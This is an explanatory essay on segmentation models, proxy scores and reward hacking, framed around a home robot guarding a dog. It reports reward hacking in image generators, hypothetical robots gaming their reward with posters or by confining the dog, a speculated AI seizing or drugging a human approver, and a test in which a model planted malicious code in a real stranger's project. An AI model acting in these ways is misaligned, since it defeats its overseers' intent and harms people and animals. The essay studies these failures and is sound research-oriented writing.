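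More data can correct a wrong boundary if the camera can detect the edge. For example, more masks of dogs in infrared images would teach a model what their edges look like in infrared. But if the dog and the floor are the same temperature, the robot needs a sensor other than the infrared camera to find the edge.

SAM's estimates of overlap are only a weak sign that a boundary is doubtful. They helped only slightly in the tests of movable objects, where SAM 2's most confident mask was little better than a random one. SAM 3's score for a text prompt measures how well a candidate matches the phrase, so the dog could score 0.95 even if its mask left out the tail.

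More data also helps with wrong names, as the results on polyps and food show. The most useful data probably includes contrasts, such as lifelike statues labelled as not living. SAM 3 has a signal for wrong names, its presence score, but the score was too high for many of the false names in Liang and colleagues' test, and Wu and colleagues found cases where it was far too low.

On photographs of camouflaged animals, SAM 3 accepted the prompt "camouflaged object" only 2% of the time, so it returned almost no masks. SAM 3 also makes a separate map of all the pixels that match a phrase. Wu and colleagues examined this map before the presence score affected it, and found that its average overlap with the correct answer was 0.47 for the same prompt. When they set the presence score to 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap of SAM 3's usual output rose from 0.01 to 0.47, so SAM 3 had located many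 of the animals but its presence score had kept them out of the output.

Wording also had a large effect on whether SAM 3 accepted a phrase. On pictures that all contained something transparent, it accepted "glass" 93% of the time and "see-through object" 1% of the time, although its maps for the two phrases were almost equally accurate, with overlaps of 0.88 and 0.84. On the pictures of camouflaged animals, it accepted the species name 67% of the time and "camouflaged animal" 6% of the time. SAM 3.1 behaved similarly.

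A low presence score can therefore mean that the object is absent or that the phrase is unfamiliar to SAM 3. Always setting the score to 1 wouldn't solve this, because the model could then never report that an object is absent. A robot could try several wordings and treat differing results as a warning. It could also use a second model to check whether the object is present. A Llama model used this way improved SAM 3's benchmark score.

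More data doesn't settle a question on which people disagree. Suppose half of all annotators would include the frame when labeling a mirror. The standard error of the estimated share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), which falls from 0.29 with three annotators to 0.03 with 300, but the annotators are still evenly split. A developer can get consistent labels by writing a rule about frames, but then the model learns the developer's decision.

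A model's score could in principle reveal such a split, since two equally common interpretations should each get about 0.5. But a score of 0.5 could also mean that the picture is too dark to show something everyone would recognise in better light. The robot should turn on a lamp if the room is dark, but ask its owners which interpretation they want if people disagree.

SAM 3's ambiguity head makes the split harder to notice, because it chooses one interpretation to avoid returning conflicting masks. But the classifier that makes this choice might still provide a warning, and the robot could show its owners both masks when the classifier rates both interpretations about equally likely. Researchers could test this on SA-Co/Gold by checking whether the classifier tends to give such similar ratings where the annotators disagreed.

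Even that signal would work only for disagreements that appear in the training data. If nobody has labelled a robot dog, the model has no disagreement to learn from, as in the Schiavo case. If the toy had fur and a wagging tail, SAM 3's score for "dog" might well be high, even though the family had never discussed whether to count it as one.

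## What happens when a system optimises a segmenter's score?

A home robot that uses its segmenter only to see will occasionally come across a convincing poster of a dog. A robot that chooses its actions to raise the segmenter's score is much more likely to end up in front of one, because it searches for whatever scores highest. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owners want. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so high that it stops tracking what it stood for. When an AI system does this during training, researchers usually call it reward hacking.

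Tests on ordinary images are weak evidence that a segmenter will stay accurate when a system optimises its score. They measure how often the segmenter is right across a collected set of images, while a search returns the one image or plan with the highest score. Suppose one view in 100,000 gets a near-maximum score for "dog" when no dog is there. A test with 1,000 images has about a 1% chance of including such a view. A robot that compares a million possible views would have about ten to choose from.

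### The best of a thousand

Suppose a system picks the option with the highest score, where

score = true value + error

The true value and the error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 scores is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Because the true value and the error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of any given score on average. The winner's score is therefore expected to consist of about 2.3 of true value and 2.3 of error.

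| Options compared | Best score | Its expected true value | Expected true value if the system could see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The score exaggerates how good the winner is, but the search still helps, and searching further keeps helping.

That changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x, for any x above 1. The largest of 1,000 such errors is usually over 1,000, and the second largest is typically about half as big. The true values still run from about −3 to 3, so they hardly affect which option wins. The winner's expected true value is about 0.002, practically the same as for an option picked at random, and searching through more options brings it closer to zero.

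So a noisy score can be safe to optimise. The risk depends mostly on the size of its rarest errors, which ordinary tests seldom include.

### A robot rewarded for seeing a dog

Suppose the family's robot gets a reward equal to its segmenter's score for "dog", because its developers assumed a robot that can see the dog can keep it safe. The robot could raise the score in ways that also help the owners, such as turning on a lamp or moving to where the blanket doesn't hide the dog. It could also raise the score without helping them, by facing a poster of a dog or putting a plush toy in front of the camera.

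SAM 3's score can't exceed 1, which limits the size of any single error, but even a small error can make the wrong object score higher. If the sleeping dog scores 0.86, as in the earlier example, and a life-size poster in good light scores 0.97, the robot gets a higher reward from the poster. If both score 0.99, the reward doesn't favour the dog.

How much this matters depends on how widely the robot can search. If it can only choose between a few paths through the living room, it will mostly find better views of the dog. A robot that can move objects and learns by trial and error for months has many more options.

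Optimisation can also favour routes where the segmenter misses a real dog. Feng and colleagues' safety filter overrides commands that would take the robot too close to an object it has masked. Suppose a planner learned by trial and error to find the fastest routes that such a filter allows. The filter wouldn't slow the robot down where the segmenter missed the dog, so the planner would tend to learn those routes, even though nobody rewarded it for the segmenter's error.

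### The argument over generated faces

People have used pictures of faces to argue about whether learned concepts survive this kind of search. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) responds to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine whose goals leave out boredom might create a future that repeats a single perfect moment forever.

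Grace replies that this shows what happens when someone removes a whole component of human values, and reveals little about smaller errors. A system that learns from many examples seems more likely to make small errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website of generated faces had an unusual shape, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace suspects many people formed their view when the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and didn't revise it after deep learning. Grace thinks an AI system that learned someone's values as well as current systems learn faces might carry them out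 better than that person does.

Nate Soares answered that he would be impressed when the image that a model considers most face-like looks human.

Critics of this reply pointed out that "most face-like" could mean either the most typical output of a generator, which turns random numbers into a picture, or the picture that gets the highest possible score from a network trained to recognise faces. One critic set all the input numbers to zero in a well-known face generator and got an ordinary human face. Several people on both sides expected the highest-scoring picture to look strange, but the critics said that people make portraits by sampling one of many plausible faces from a generator, not by searching for the highest score.

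Soares's defenders think the second meaning is the relevant one. One of them argued that someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't benefit much from a system that produces typical essays, and that the most probable essay might just be one word repeated. That person needs a judge of quality that stays reliable for the best candidates. A system that chooses between plans by their scores needs such a judge too, and a good face generator doesn't prove that anyone can build one.

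A longer published reply to Grace accepts that some small errors are harmless. Suppose a learned score U′ is never more than ε away from the true value U. If s′ is the option with the highest learned score and s\* is the one that is truly best, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s\*) − ε ≥ U(s\*) − 2ε

so choosing by the learned score loses at most 2ε. The reply's objection is that this bound has to hold for every option. A more likely kind of error is a score that is almost perfect in situations people understand and completely wrong in a few others, such as when someone has tampered with the sensors. The reply also argues that producing typical faces only requires copying existing examples, while a system meant to outperform people has no examples of that performance to copy.

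Two other people discussed Grace's essay in a recorded conversation. One expected a face generator to produce a very unrealistic face perhaps once or twice in a million attempts. That is fine for portraits, because the mistake does almost no harm and the developers can correct it, but it could be disastrous if a system acted on the mistake when the stakes were high. The other speaker said he would trust a generator to draw a face even if the whole world depended on it. Both agreed that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly by looking at it, but can't always tell whether an action had good results, as in ARC's example of the stolen diamond and the hacked camera.

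The critics also argued that planning could work by sampling too. A system could learn what plausible futures look like and use a score only to steer towards better ones, as some image generators use a classifier to steer towards a requested subject. One critic acknowledged that stronger steering produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. A defender of Soares replied that this method works for faces because faces are common in the training data. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, however good the classifier steering it. A system asked to do something unprecedented would have a similar problem.

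Most participants agree that generators have learned what faces look like. They disagree about whether future systems will sample from what they have learned or search for whatever scores highest. Some of Grace's critics raise a separate objection, that a machine could learn human values and not act on them.

Grace has the stronger argument about learning, because modern generators do capture the parts of a face that a person would forget to list. But this doesn't show that a learned score is safe to maximise, and developers already train systems to raise learned scores. Reinforcement learning usually starts with a model that produces typical outputs and pushes it towards higher-scoring ones, so it falls somewhere between the scenarios the two sides describe.

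### Image generators trained on a detector's score

The closest experiments use image generators instead of robots, and older detectors and segmenters instead of SAM 3. The generator makes several pictures for each prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of picture more likely. *PAST*, published in August 2026, describes reward hacking in these generators as unresolved, and lists distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns among its effects.

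In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several scorers separately. One was Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that developers often combine with SAM. The reward depended on whether Grounding DINO could detect what the prompt described. Over about 3,000 training steps, this reward rose steadily while separate measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell.

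The pictures became simpler, with the requested objects placed prominently. Many also had structural faults. Across the different scorers, these included distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why training hadn't removed these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one faultless and one faulty picture for the same prompt. Grounding DINO's reward was higher for the faultless picture in 46 pairs and for the faulty one in only 13. In the other 143 pairs (71%), the two rewards were equal, so they gave the generator no training signal to avoid the faults. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", for example, both pictures got the full reward of 1.0. A home robot would have the same problem if the dog and the poster both scored 0.99.

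Training against the detector did improve some scores. On WISE, a separate benchmark whose judge is also a model, the generator's realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.41, and its prompt-matching score rose from 0.24 to 0.29. These gains are in tension with the falling quality measures, and suggest that the generator made some real progress while it exploited the detector's blind spots.

### Training against a segmenter

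GenEval, a popular test of image generators, comes even closer to a segmenter's score because its scorer includes a segmenter. The test has 553 prompts such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear". A segmenter trained on COCO detects the objects, CLIP classifies their colours with the background masked out, and a program compares their positions. Researchers were still using its official segmenter in November 2026, for instance in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026).

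The scorer, GenEval, now rejects many good pictures. *EPIC* (2026) describes a method for making generators follow complicated prompts. GenEval failed 227 of the pictures made with this method, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the requirements. This audit covered only the failures, so it doesn't show how many bad pictures GenEval accepted, and those are the mistakes a generator could exploit.

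Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgments on pictures from eight generators. When GenEval was new, its results matched people's judgments on 83% of pictures. GenEval still gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 generator, about the same score as people did (44.8% against 42.5%), but it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. The researchers attribute the widening gap to changes in what generators draw. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people, and in one example the segmenter labelled a newer generator's dining table a bench.

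As far as the study shows, no one trained those generators to exploit this gap, so it is mainly ordinary distribution shift. But it helps interpret an experiment that did train a generator on GenEval's scorer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used the scorer's output as a reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For prompts about counting, the reward was

1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

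so a picture in which the segmenter found three of four requested dogs would get 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The generator's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%.

That is higher than any generator scored in Kamath and colleagues' study. The best of them scored 87.2% on GenEval, with more detailed versions of the prompts, while people scored the same pictures at 94.8%. A generator that satisfied people nearly every time would therefore probably still fall short of 95% on GenEval, unless it also drew things in a way the segmenter recognises. Besides learning to count better, Liu and colleagues' generator has probably learned to draw this way.

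Some of the improvement carries over to new tests. Liu and colleagues trained the generator on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where the score rose from 64% to 90%. When prompts asked for five or six objects, more than in training, the score rose from 13% to 48%. Both tests used the same scorer as training. On a different benchmark, with different objects and relationships, the score for object counts rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and the score for textures fell slightly.

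*GenSeg-R1* (2026) uses a segmenter to calculate a reward, but measures success against the correct masks in a dataset. It trains a vision-language model to find an object from a description and pass a box and points to SAM 2. The main reward is the overlap between SAM 2's mask and the correct one. If SAM 2 outlines a plush toy when the correct mask covers the dog, the reward is low even if SAM 2 is confident. A robot in a living room has no correct mask for what it sees, so its developers can use this design only on pictures that someone has already labelled.

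### Agents, cameras and altered pixels

Experiments with agents are closer to the case of the home robot, because an agent can change what the camera sees. In 2023, researchers trained a simulated humanoid by rewarding it when CLIP scored the camera picture as matching a sentence, such as one describing a humanoid robot kneeling. It learned to kneel and to do the splits, but not to stand on one leg. So a learned score can still be useful when an agent is trained to raise it, at least for simple poses in a simulation with few ways to cheat.

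In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgments of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Like a segmenter's score, human judgments can reward a system that hasn't done the task, in this case because people saw the scene from only one view. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth.

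In 2014, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for the kind of picture that Soares asked about, one that would get the highest score from a classifier. Many of the results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but the classifier labelled them as particular objects with over 99% confidence. Those networks are old, and the search could set every pixel freely, which a robot can't do by moving around a room.

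Researchers have attacked SAM in a similar way, using the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects its output, to find changes that people can barely see. These changes can make SAM lose a mask or draw it in the wrong place, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't extend to every picture close to them. The attacks are weaker evidence of how often a robot would find such errors by arranging real objects, since lighting and camera angle would spoil many finely tuned patterns. But posters and plush toys don't need fine tuning to cause errors. In Liang and colleagues' test, SAM 3 often made errors on objects shown in a changed material, without any such tuning.

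### Retraining the scorer

If a search finds pictures that fool the scorer, developers can add them to its training data with the right labels. SAM 3's hard negatives, described earlier, are a mild version of this. They made the model much better at judging whether a phrase applied.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) applies the idea continuously. Its scorer keeps training alongside the generator and learns to distinguish generated pictures from good reference pictures, so a trick that works at one stage of training may stop working later. In an experiment on rendering text, this adversarial method and Flow-GRPO both reached 0.91 accuracy, up from 0.58 for the original generator. The adversarial method won 85.3% of the aesthetic comparisons. But the researchers found that training for text still slightly reduced aesthetic quality, and that training for human preference tended to reduce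 image quality.

Retraining can also change what a score-maximising image looks like. In 2019, researchers at MIT trained a classifier on pictures altered to fool it. Optimising an image to raise this classifier's score for a category often produced something people could recognise. This partly meets Soares's challenge, although it is easier for something to look like a dog than to be one.

One participant in the argument over faces pointed out that the retraining has to continue, because if developers stop updating the scorer while the system it scores keeps learning, the system can find whatever errors remain. Each update also requires someone to notice that the new examples are wrong. A malformed tennis racket is easy to spot, but if the robot has learned to sit in front of a poster, its owners will notice only if they check the room as well as the score.

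### Combining scorers

Averaging several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. In the earlier numerical example, averaging two scores with independent normal errors raises the expected true value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 options from 2.3 to about 2.6. If both scorers always make the same error, the expected value stays at 2.3.

Hong and colleagues found that combining Grounding DINO with a scorer for human preference made training more stable but only partly prevented reward hacking. The pictures were still unrealistic and too saturated, because training remained biased towards raising the human-preference score, which is higher for vivid colours. They also had structural faults, which neither scorer reliably penalised. The researchers then built ArtifactReward to score those faults, using a vision-language model prompted to judge whether a picture contains them. They refined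 the prompt with about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward gave the picture without such faults the higher score in 161 of 202 pairs.

| Scorers used in training | Realism on WISE | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.36 | |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Human preference | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO and human preference | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| An existing combination of four scorers | 0.49 | 0.56 |

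Grounding DINO with ArtifactReward did better on realism than the existing combination of four scorers, so what a new scorer can detect seems to matter more than the number of scorers. But ArtifactReward is still a proxy. It chose the faulty picture in 39 pairs, and a longer search against it might find more such cases.

The poster that fools the home robot's segmenter would probably also fool a second one trained on similar photographs. A depth camera and a heat sensor would add more protection because they make different mistakes. To get a high score, the robot would then need to find something with the shape and warmth of a dog, and in most homes the dog itself would be the easiest match to find.

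### Limiting the search

Developers can also limit how far training moves a system from its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty, so that the generator maximised

average score − β × KL(trained generator ‖ original generator)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained generator's distribution of pictures differs from the original's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest case, the best solution gives each picture x a probability proportional to

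p₀(x) × exp(score(x) / β)

where p₀(x) is its probability under the original generator. When β is very large, the generator mostly samples what it had already learned to make. As β approaches zero, it puts more and more of its probability on the highest-scoring pictures. The two sides in the argument over faces are describing opposite ends of this scale.

The penalty made a large difference to picture quality:

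| | Original generator | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| Image quality (DeQA) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Human preference (ImageReward) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |

The last two rows come from automatic scorers that weren't part of the reward. With the penalty, the generator reached the same GenEval score and kept nearly all of its image quality. Liu and colleagues report that training with the penalty takes longer and that reward hacking still occurs for some prompts. *GDRO* (2026) shows cases where Flow-GRPO got a high score with oversized text and unnatural pictures, and it proposes a corrected score that accounts for signs of reward hacking.

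A penalty on the average difference can also miss rare but extreme behaviour. Suppose a system behaves normally 99% of the time, and 1% of the time does something that the original would have done once in a million attempts. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08

For comparison, always picking the best of 1,000 options has a divergence of about 5.9. If the rare behaviour is overscored by 1,000, it adds about 10 to the average score for a tiny penalty. If the score can't exceed 1, as with SAM 3, the same behaviour adds at most 0.01. A cap on the score and a limit on the search therefore protect against different things and work better together.

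The main objection to limiting the search is that it also rules out good options unlike anything in the original behaviour. This could be a serious drawback for a system meant to discover new medicines. A robot watching a dog has little need for novel plans, so its developers could restrict it to familiar movements around the house and lose very little.

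## If an AI picks out the right objects, does it value them rightly?

A robot limited to familiar movements is less likely to end up watching a poster, but it could still treat the family's dog badly. Suppose its segmenter never makes a mistake, so its mask covers the dog whenever the dog is in view and stays empty otherwise. The robot's goal would still determine how it used that information.

### A perfect smile detector

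At the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a machine whose concept of a smile covers every expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. If the machine's goal is to produce smiles, it will seem to work well while it is weak, because the only way it can get smiles is to please its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a person's face into a permanent smile and start copying it.

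In the previous section, a search did harm by finding errors in a score. The smile detector makes no errors, but people care about smiles mainly as a sign that someone is happy, and a powerful machine can produce smiles without making anyone happy.

In 2004 Hibbard changed the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could manufacture agreement, just as it could manufacture smiles, by mass-producing things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

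The same thing can happen to the dog. Suppose the robot's reward is the share of the day that the dog is in view, measured without error. On a good day, a neighbour takes the dog out for two hours, and the reward is 22/24, or about 0.92. If the robot shuts the dog in the utility room and stays beside it all day, the reward is 1.0, even if there is no water in the room. The mask is correct on both days. A better segmenter wouldn't help, and a sensor that detected thirst would help only if the reward also depended on thirst.

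Yudkowsky had told a similar story a year earlier in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Someone in a wheelchair wants to get their mother out of a burning building, using a device that makes specified outcomes happen. The device matches a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, then selects the rest of her body because it is connected to them. This correctly picks her out, much as a segmenter does after a click on someone's face. But when the user asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building, the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

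If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that the user would have to keep adding exceptions until the wish contained their entire morality, because any part of it might turn out to matter. In one of his examples, it would be acceptable for the family dog to die while fetching a firefighter, but better if it survived. Even perfect segmentation masks of the mother and the dog don't include that preference.

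The device is an extreme case because it can bring about almost anything physically possible. A robot that only vacuums and carries things has far fewer ways to go wrong. The story also assumes that the user can enter only a physical quantity, such as a distance. Today someone could describe the emergency to a language model and ask whether blowing up the building would count as a rescue, and the answer would almost certainly be no.

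### Knowing and caring

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much such answers help. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", rather than forcing an AI to do what people want, as novices think. Yudkowsky and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have since said that a powerful AI would of course understand what people value, and that the hard part was always making it care.

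Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this account leaves out a step between understanding and caring. Developers also need a specification, a function they can consult that rates outcomes about as well as a person would. For the dog, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What it would mean for the dog |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The system can predict that a dog shut in a hot room will suffer |
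| Specification | When the owners ask, it reliably rates the hot room as worse than the garden |
| Caring | It opens the door |

A system can understand human values without giving people a specification of them, because it might lie or refuse to answer. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He argues that MIRI expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 showed the specification to be easier than expected. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually followed the intention behind an instruction.

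As evidence, Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares described a scene from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for fictional AI, and said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about. Soares also treated getting the objective right and connecting it to the AI's choices as separate tasks.

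Old texts also support MIRI's defenders. The perfect smile detector appears in the same 2008 essay as the line about communication. A MIRI research agenda from 2017 compares AI systems to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and keep using contraceptives. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the story of the burning building. He says the story is about how complex human values are, and therefore how much an AI's goals would have to contain, and was never about what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

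Barnett has the better reading of the history. MIRI's writers did worry from early on about whether an AI would care about what humans value, but the phrase "one of communication" is hard to reconcile with the claim that caring was always the main difficulty. They may have expected good language understanding to arrive too late to be useful. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were true, developers could never have consulted a machine that understood them while still deciding on its goals. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't foresee such capable language models so early.

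Researchers still disagree about what a good specification makes possible. Barnett thinks developers who have a function that rates outcomes well only need to get an AI to pursue it, which should be easier than getting the AI to pursue something as complicated as human value directly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can put a function directly into an AI. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person who presses a button to show approval, and the AI may come to pursue the button press itself. It could then drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

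Barnett expects developers to keep control of the button. In his view, judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it, and developers can use tools without goals of their own to help them judge. This is convincing for a water bowl, which the owners can check at a glance, but less so for a medicine the robot has chosen for the dog, since its effects might not show for months.

Another participant argued that the complexity of human values has little to do with whether an AI will care about them. Suppose it takes N bits to write a goal down and training produces a random goal of that length. The chance of getting the intended one is 1 in 2^N, or about one in a billion for a simple goal of 30 bits. So if developers can't steer what training produces, they are very unlikely to get even very simple values, and if they can, complexity may not matter much. Training has produced networks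 that compute very complicated functions, but it is less clear how far it can make such a function serve as a system's goal.

Barnett later put more weight on conduct, writing that language models understand instructions and usually carry them out as their users meant them. There are serious exceptions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute simulated an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. When they added 16 pieces of information indicating that the stranger was real and unconnected to the test, the model still attacked in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person.

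Likewise, a family's robot might correctly tell them that it is wrong to leave a dog without water, but they would still need to check whether the robot had filled the bowl.

### Finding an object by its use

Robot developers usually supply the values separately from the objects. A segmenter or simulator lists the objects in the scene, and a person or language model writes rules about them. Sharing a list makes goals easier to state and check, but the rules determine what the robot protects and ignores.

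A rule may refer to an object by its use. A robot told not to wash the dog's bed must work out that the bed is the old blanket by the radiator. SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases, but Carion and colleagues tested it as a tool for a language model that can see the picture. The language model turns the request into a noun phrase, sends it to SAM 3, examines the resulting masks, and tries other phrases until the masks fit the request.

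They tested this combination, the SAM 3 Agent, on the indirect requests in ReasonSeg. The scores are average overlaps with the correct masks:

| Language model using SAM 3 | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Best earlier system | 65.0 | 61.3 |

All four language models used the same segmenter and written instructions, so the 14.8-point range on the validation set comes from how well each model interpreted the request and judged the masks. The procedure that links the language model to the segmenter may also matter, since Hamdi got only 62.0% on ReasonSeg with a newer Gemini model that used SAM 3 as a tool.

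The language model could use the dog hair covering the folded blanket and its place by the radiator to infer that the dog sleeps there, then prompt SAM 3 with "blanket". SAM 3 wouldn't need any concept of a dog's bed.

A robot's mask is equally useful for good and bad purposes. If someone asks the robot to find "the food that would make the dog ill", it may correctly outline a bar of chocolate. The mask would be the same whether the robot was about to put the chocolate in a cupboard or in the dog's bowl.

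### Choosing which objects matter

A robot learning a task from a few demonstrations can easily misinterpret them. If someone shows it how to fetch an orange, it can't tell from the demonstration alone whether the person wanted an orange or would have accepted any object. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues had a language model decide which objects are relevant and removed everything else from the robot's view.

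Their method starts with a list of the objects in the scene and their positions. For each of 29 object types and 81 colours and textures, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it mattered for the task. If the task involved "something that holds water", for example, the relevant objects might be a pan, a bowl and a container. A program then made a new picture in which the pixels of relevant objects were ones and all the others were zeros. The robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, learned to imitate the demonstrations from these pictures by minimising

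loss = average of ‖π(f(s, ℓ)) − a‖²

Here, s is the scene, ℓ is the instruction, f is the step that keeps only the relevant objects, π is the policy and a is the demonstrator's action. The policy receives only the picture that f produces, not the instruction itself.

Peng and colleagues report that these selections were similar to the ones people made by hand and took a fraction of the time. They also made the learned policies more robust to misleading patterns in the demonstrations and to ambiguous instructions. In the simulated experiments, the simulator supplied perfect masks and object names, so the results show how well a language model can choose objects without perception errors. Three of the researchers decided which objects mattered in the test tasks, so the tests measured agreement with their judgement.

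The step that removes irrelevant objects could endanger the dog. If the instruction is "sweep the floor" and the language model leaves the dog off its list of relevant objects, the dog's pixels become zeros, like the floor's. The policy then has no way to avoid the dog, however accurate the original mask was. One of Peng and colleagues' tasks was to sweep one object while avoiding another, so the list had to include both the obstacle and the target.

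There are two partial safeguards. The policy can receive the original picture alongside the simplified one, which the researchers describe as a more conservative option. In another version of the method, a person sees the proposed list and can add or remove items. An owner who noticed that the dog was missing could quickly add it without drawing a mask or knowing anything about neural networks. The same omission would be much harder to spot in a policy that had learned from raw pixels.

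People can also disagree about what matters for the same task. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends the method to account for the user's preferences when choosing the relevant features. For example, two dog owners might agree about which pixels show the dog's blanket, but one might want a laundry robot to leave it alone while the other wants it washed every week.

### Rules on a map

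Feng and colleagues' navigation filter only restricts how the robot carries out a task set elsewhere. It turns rules phrased as in speech into distances and speed limits around objects on a map. At every moment, the robot has a margin for each rule, which is positive while the robot obeys that rule. If the rule is to stay at least 0.5 metres from the dog and the robot is 0.8 metres away, the margin is 0.3 metres.

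The filter simulates many short sequences of movements and rates each one by its worst moment:

safety score = maximum over sequences of (minimum margin over the steps)

Suppose one sequence has margins of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Their smallest margins are 0.1 and 0.3, so the second is safer and the score is 0.3. When the simplest version of the filter overrides the original plan, the robot follows the safest sequence found. Feng and colleagues don't offer a formal guarantee, because the filter looks only a short way ahead and tries only a random sample of movements.

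This design avoids some of the trouble with the device in the burning building. The device made one quantity as large as possible, whereas the filter changes the robot's plan as little as it can. Once the robot is far enough from the dog, it gains nothing from more distance.

However, a filter can't make the robot do anything useful for the dog. A robot that sits on its charger all day satisfies the filter by a wide margin, even while the dog goes hungry. To prevent neglect, somebody has to give the robot a task, such as filling the dog's bowl every morning.

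Limits on distance and speed also leave out some of what people ask for. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a nurse tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. If the language model turns this into a combined limit, the robot breaks the rule only if it is too close and too fast at once. A slow robot could play loud music beside the bed and still comply, because the template has no field for noise. The rules are at least readable, so someone who checked them could see that noise was missing.

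When instructions conflict or are ambiguous, the language model is supposed to ask for clarification. That leaves the decision to people, who may disagree. Rane and colleagues, who want AI systems to learn human concepts first, point out that people disagree strongly about values despite sharing most of their concepts, and rely on governments and courts to settle many of these disputes. Two parents can both recognise the dog and the sofa and still disagree about whether the dog may sleep there.

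Even a clear rule about a known object can fail in practice. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested a filter for a robot arm. The filter takes its rules in words but applies them within a learned model of the scene instead of on a map. In each scene, the researchers named one object that the arm must not touch. They then ran the filter twice, once with a controller that steered the arm towards the forbidden object and once with a controller that steered it towards a harmless one.

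| Task | Touched the harmless object | Touched the forbidden object |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbing | 74% | 26% |
| Wiping | 56% | 38% |

A filter that ignored the rule and avoided everything equally would have similar numbers in both columns. The large gap in the grabbing task shows that the rule affected what the arm did, though the gap is much smaller for wiping. The controller was set to steer towards the forbidden object, so the last column doesn't estimate how often an ordinary robot would hit something. But a family wouldn't accept a filter that let the arm hit the dog in a quarter of such cases.

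### Finding a wrong goal

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error from a reward, and it is often hard to tell what they have learned. In 2024, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues built game-playing agents that base their decisions on a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance between a player and a ball. People can read the list and delete entries from it.

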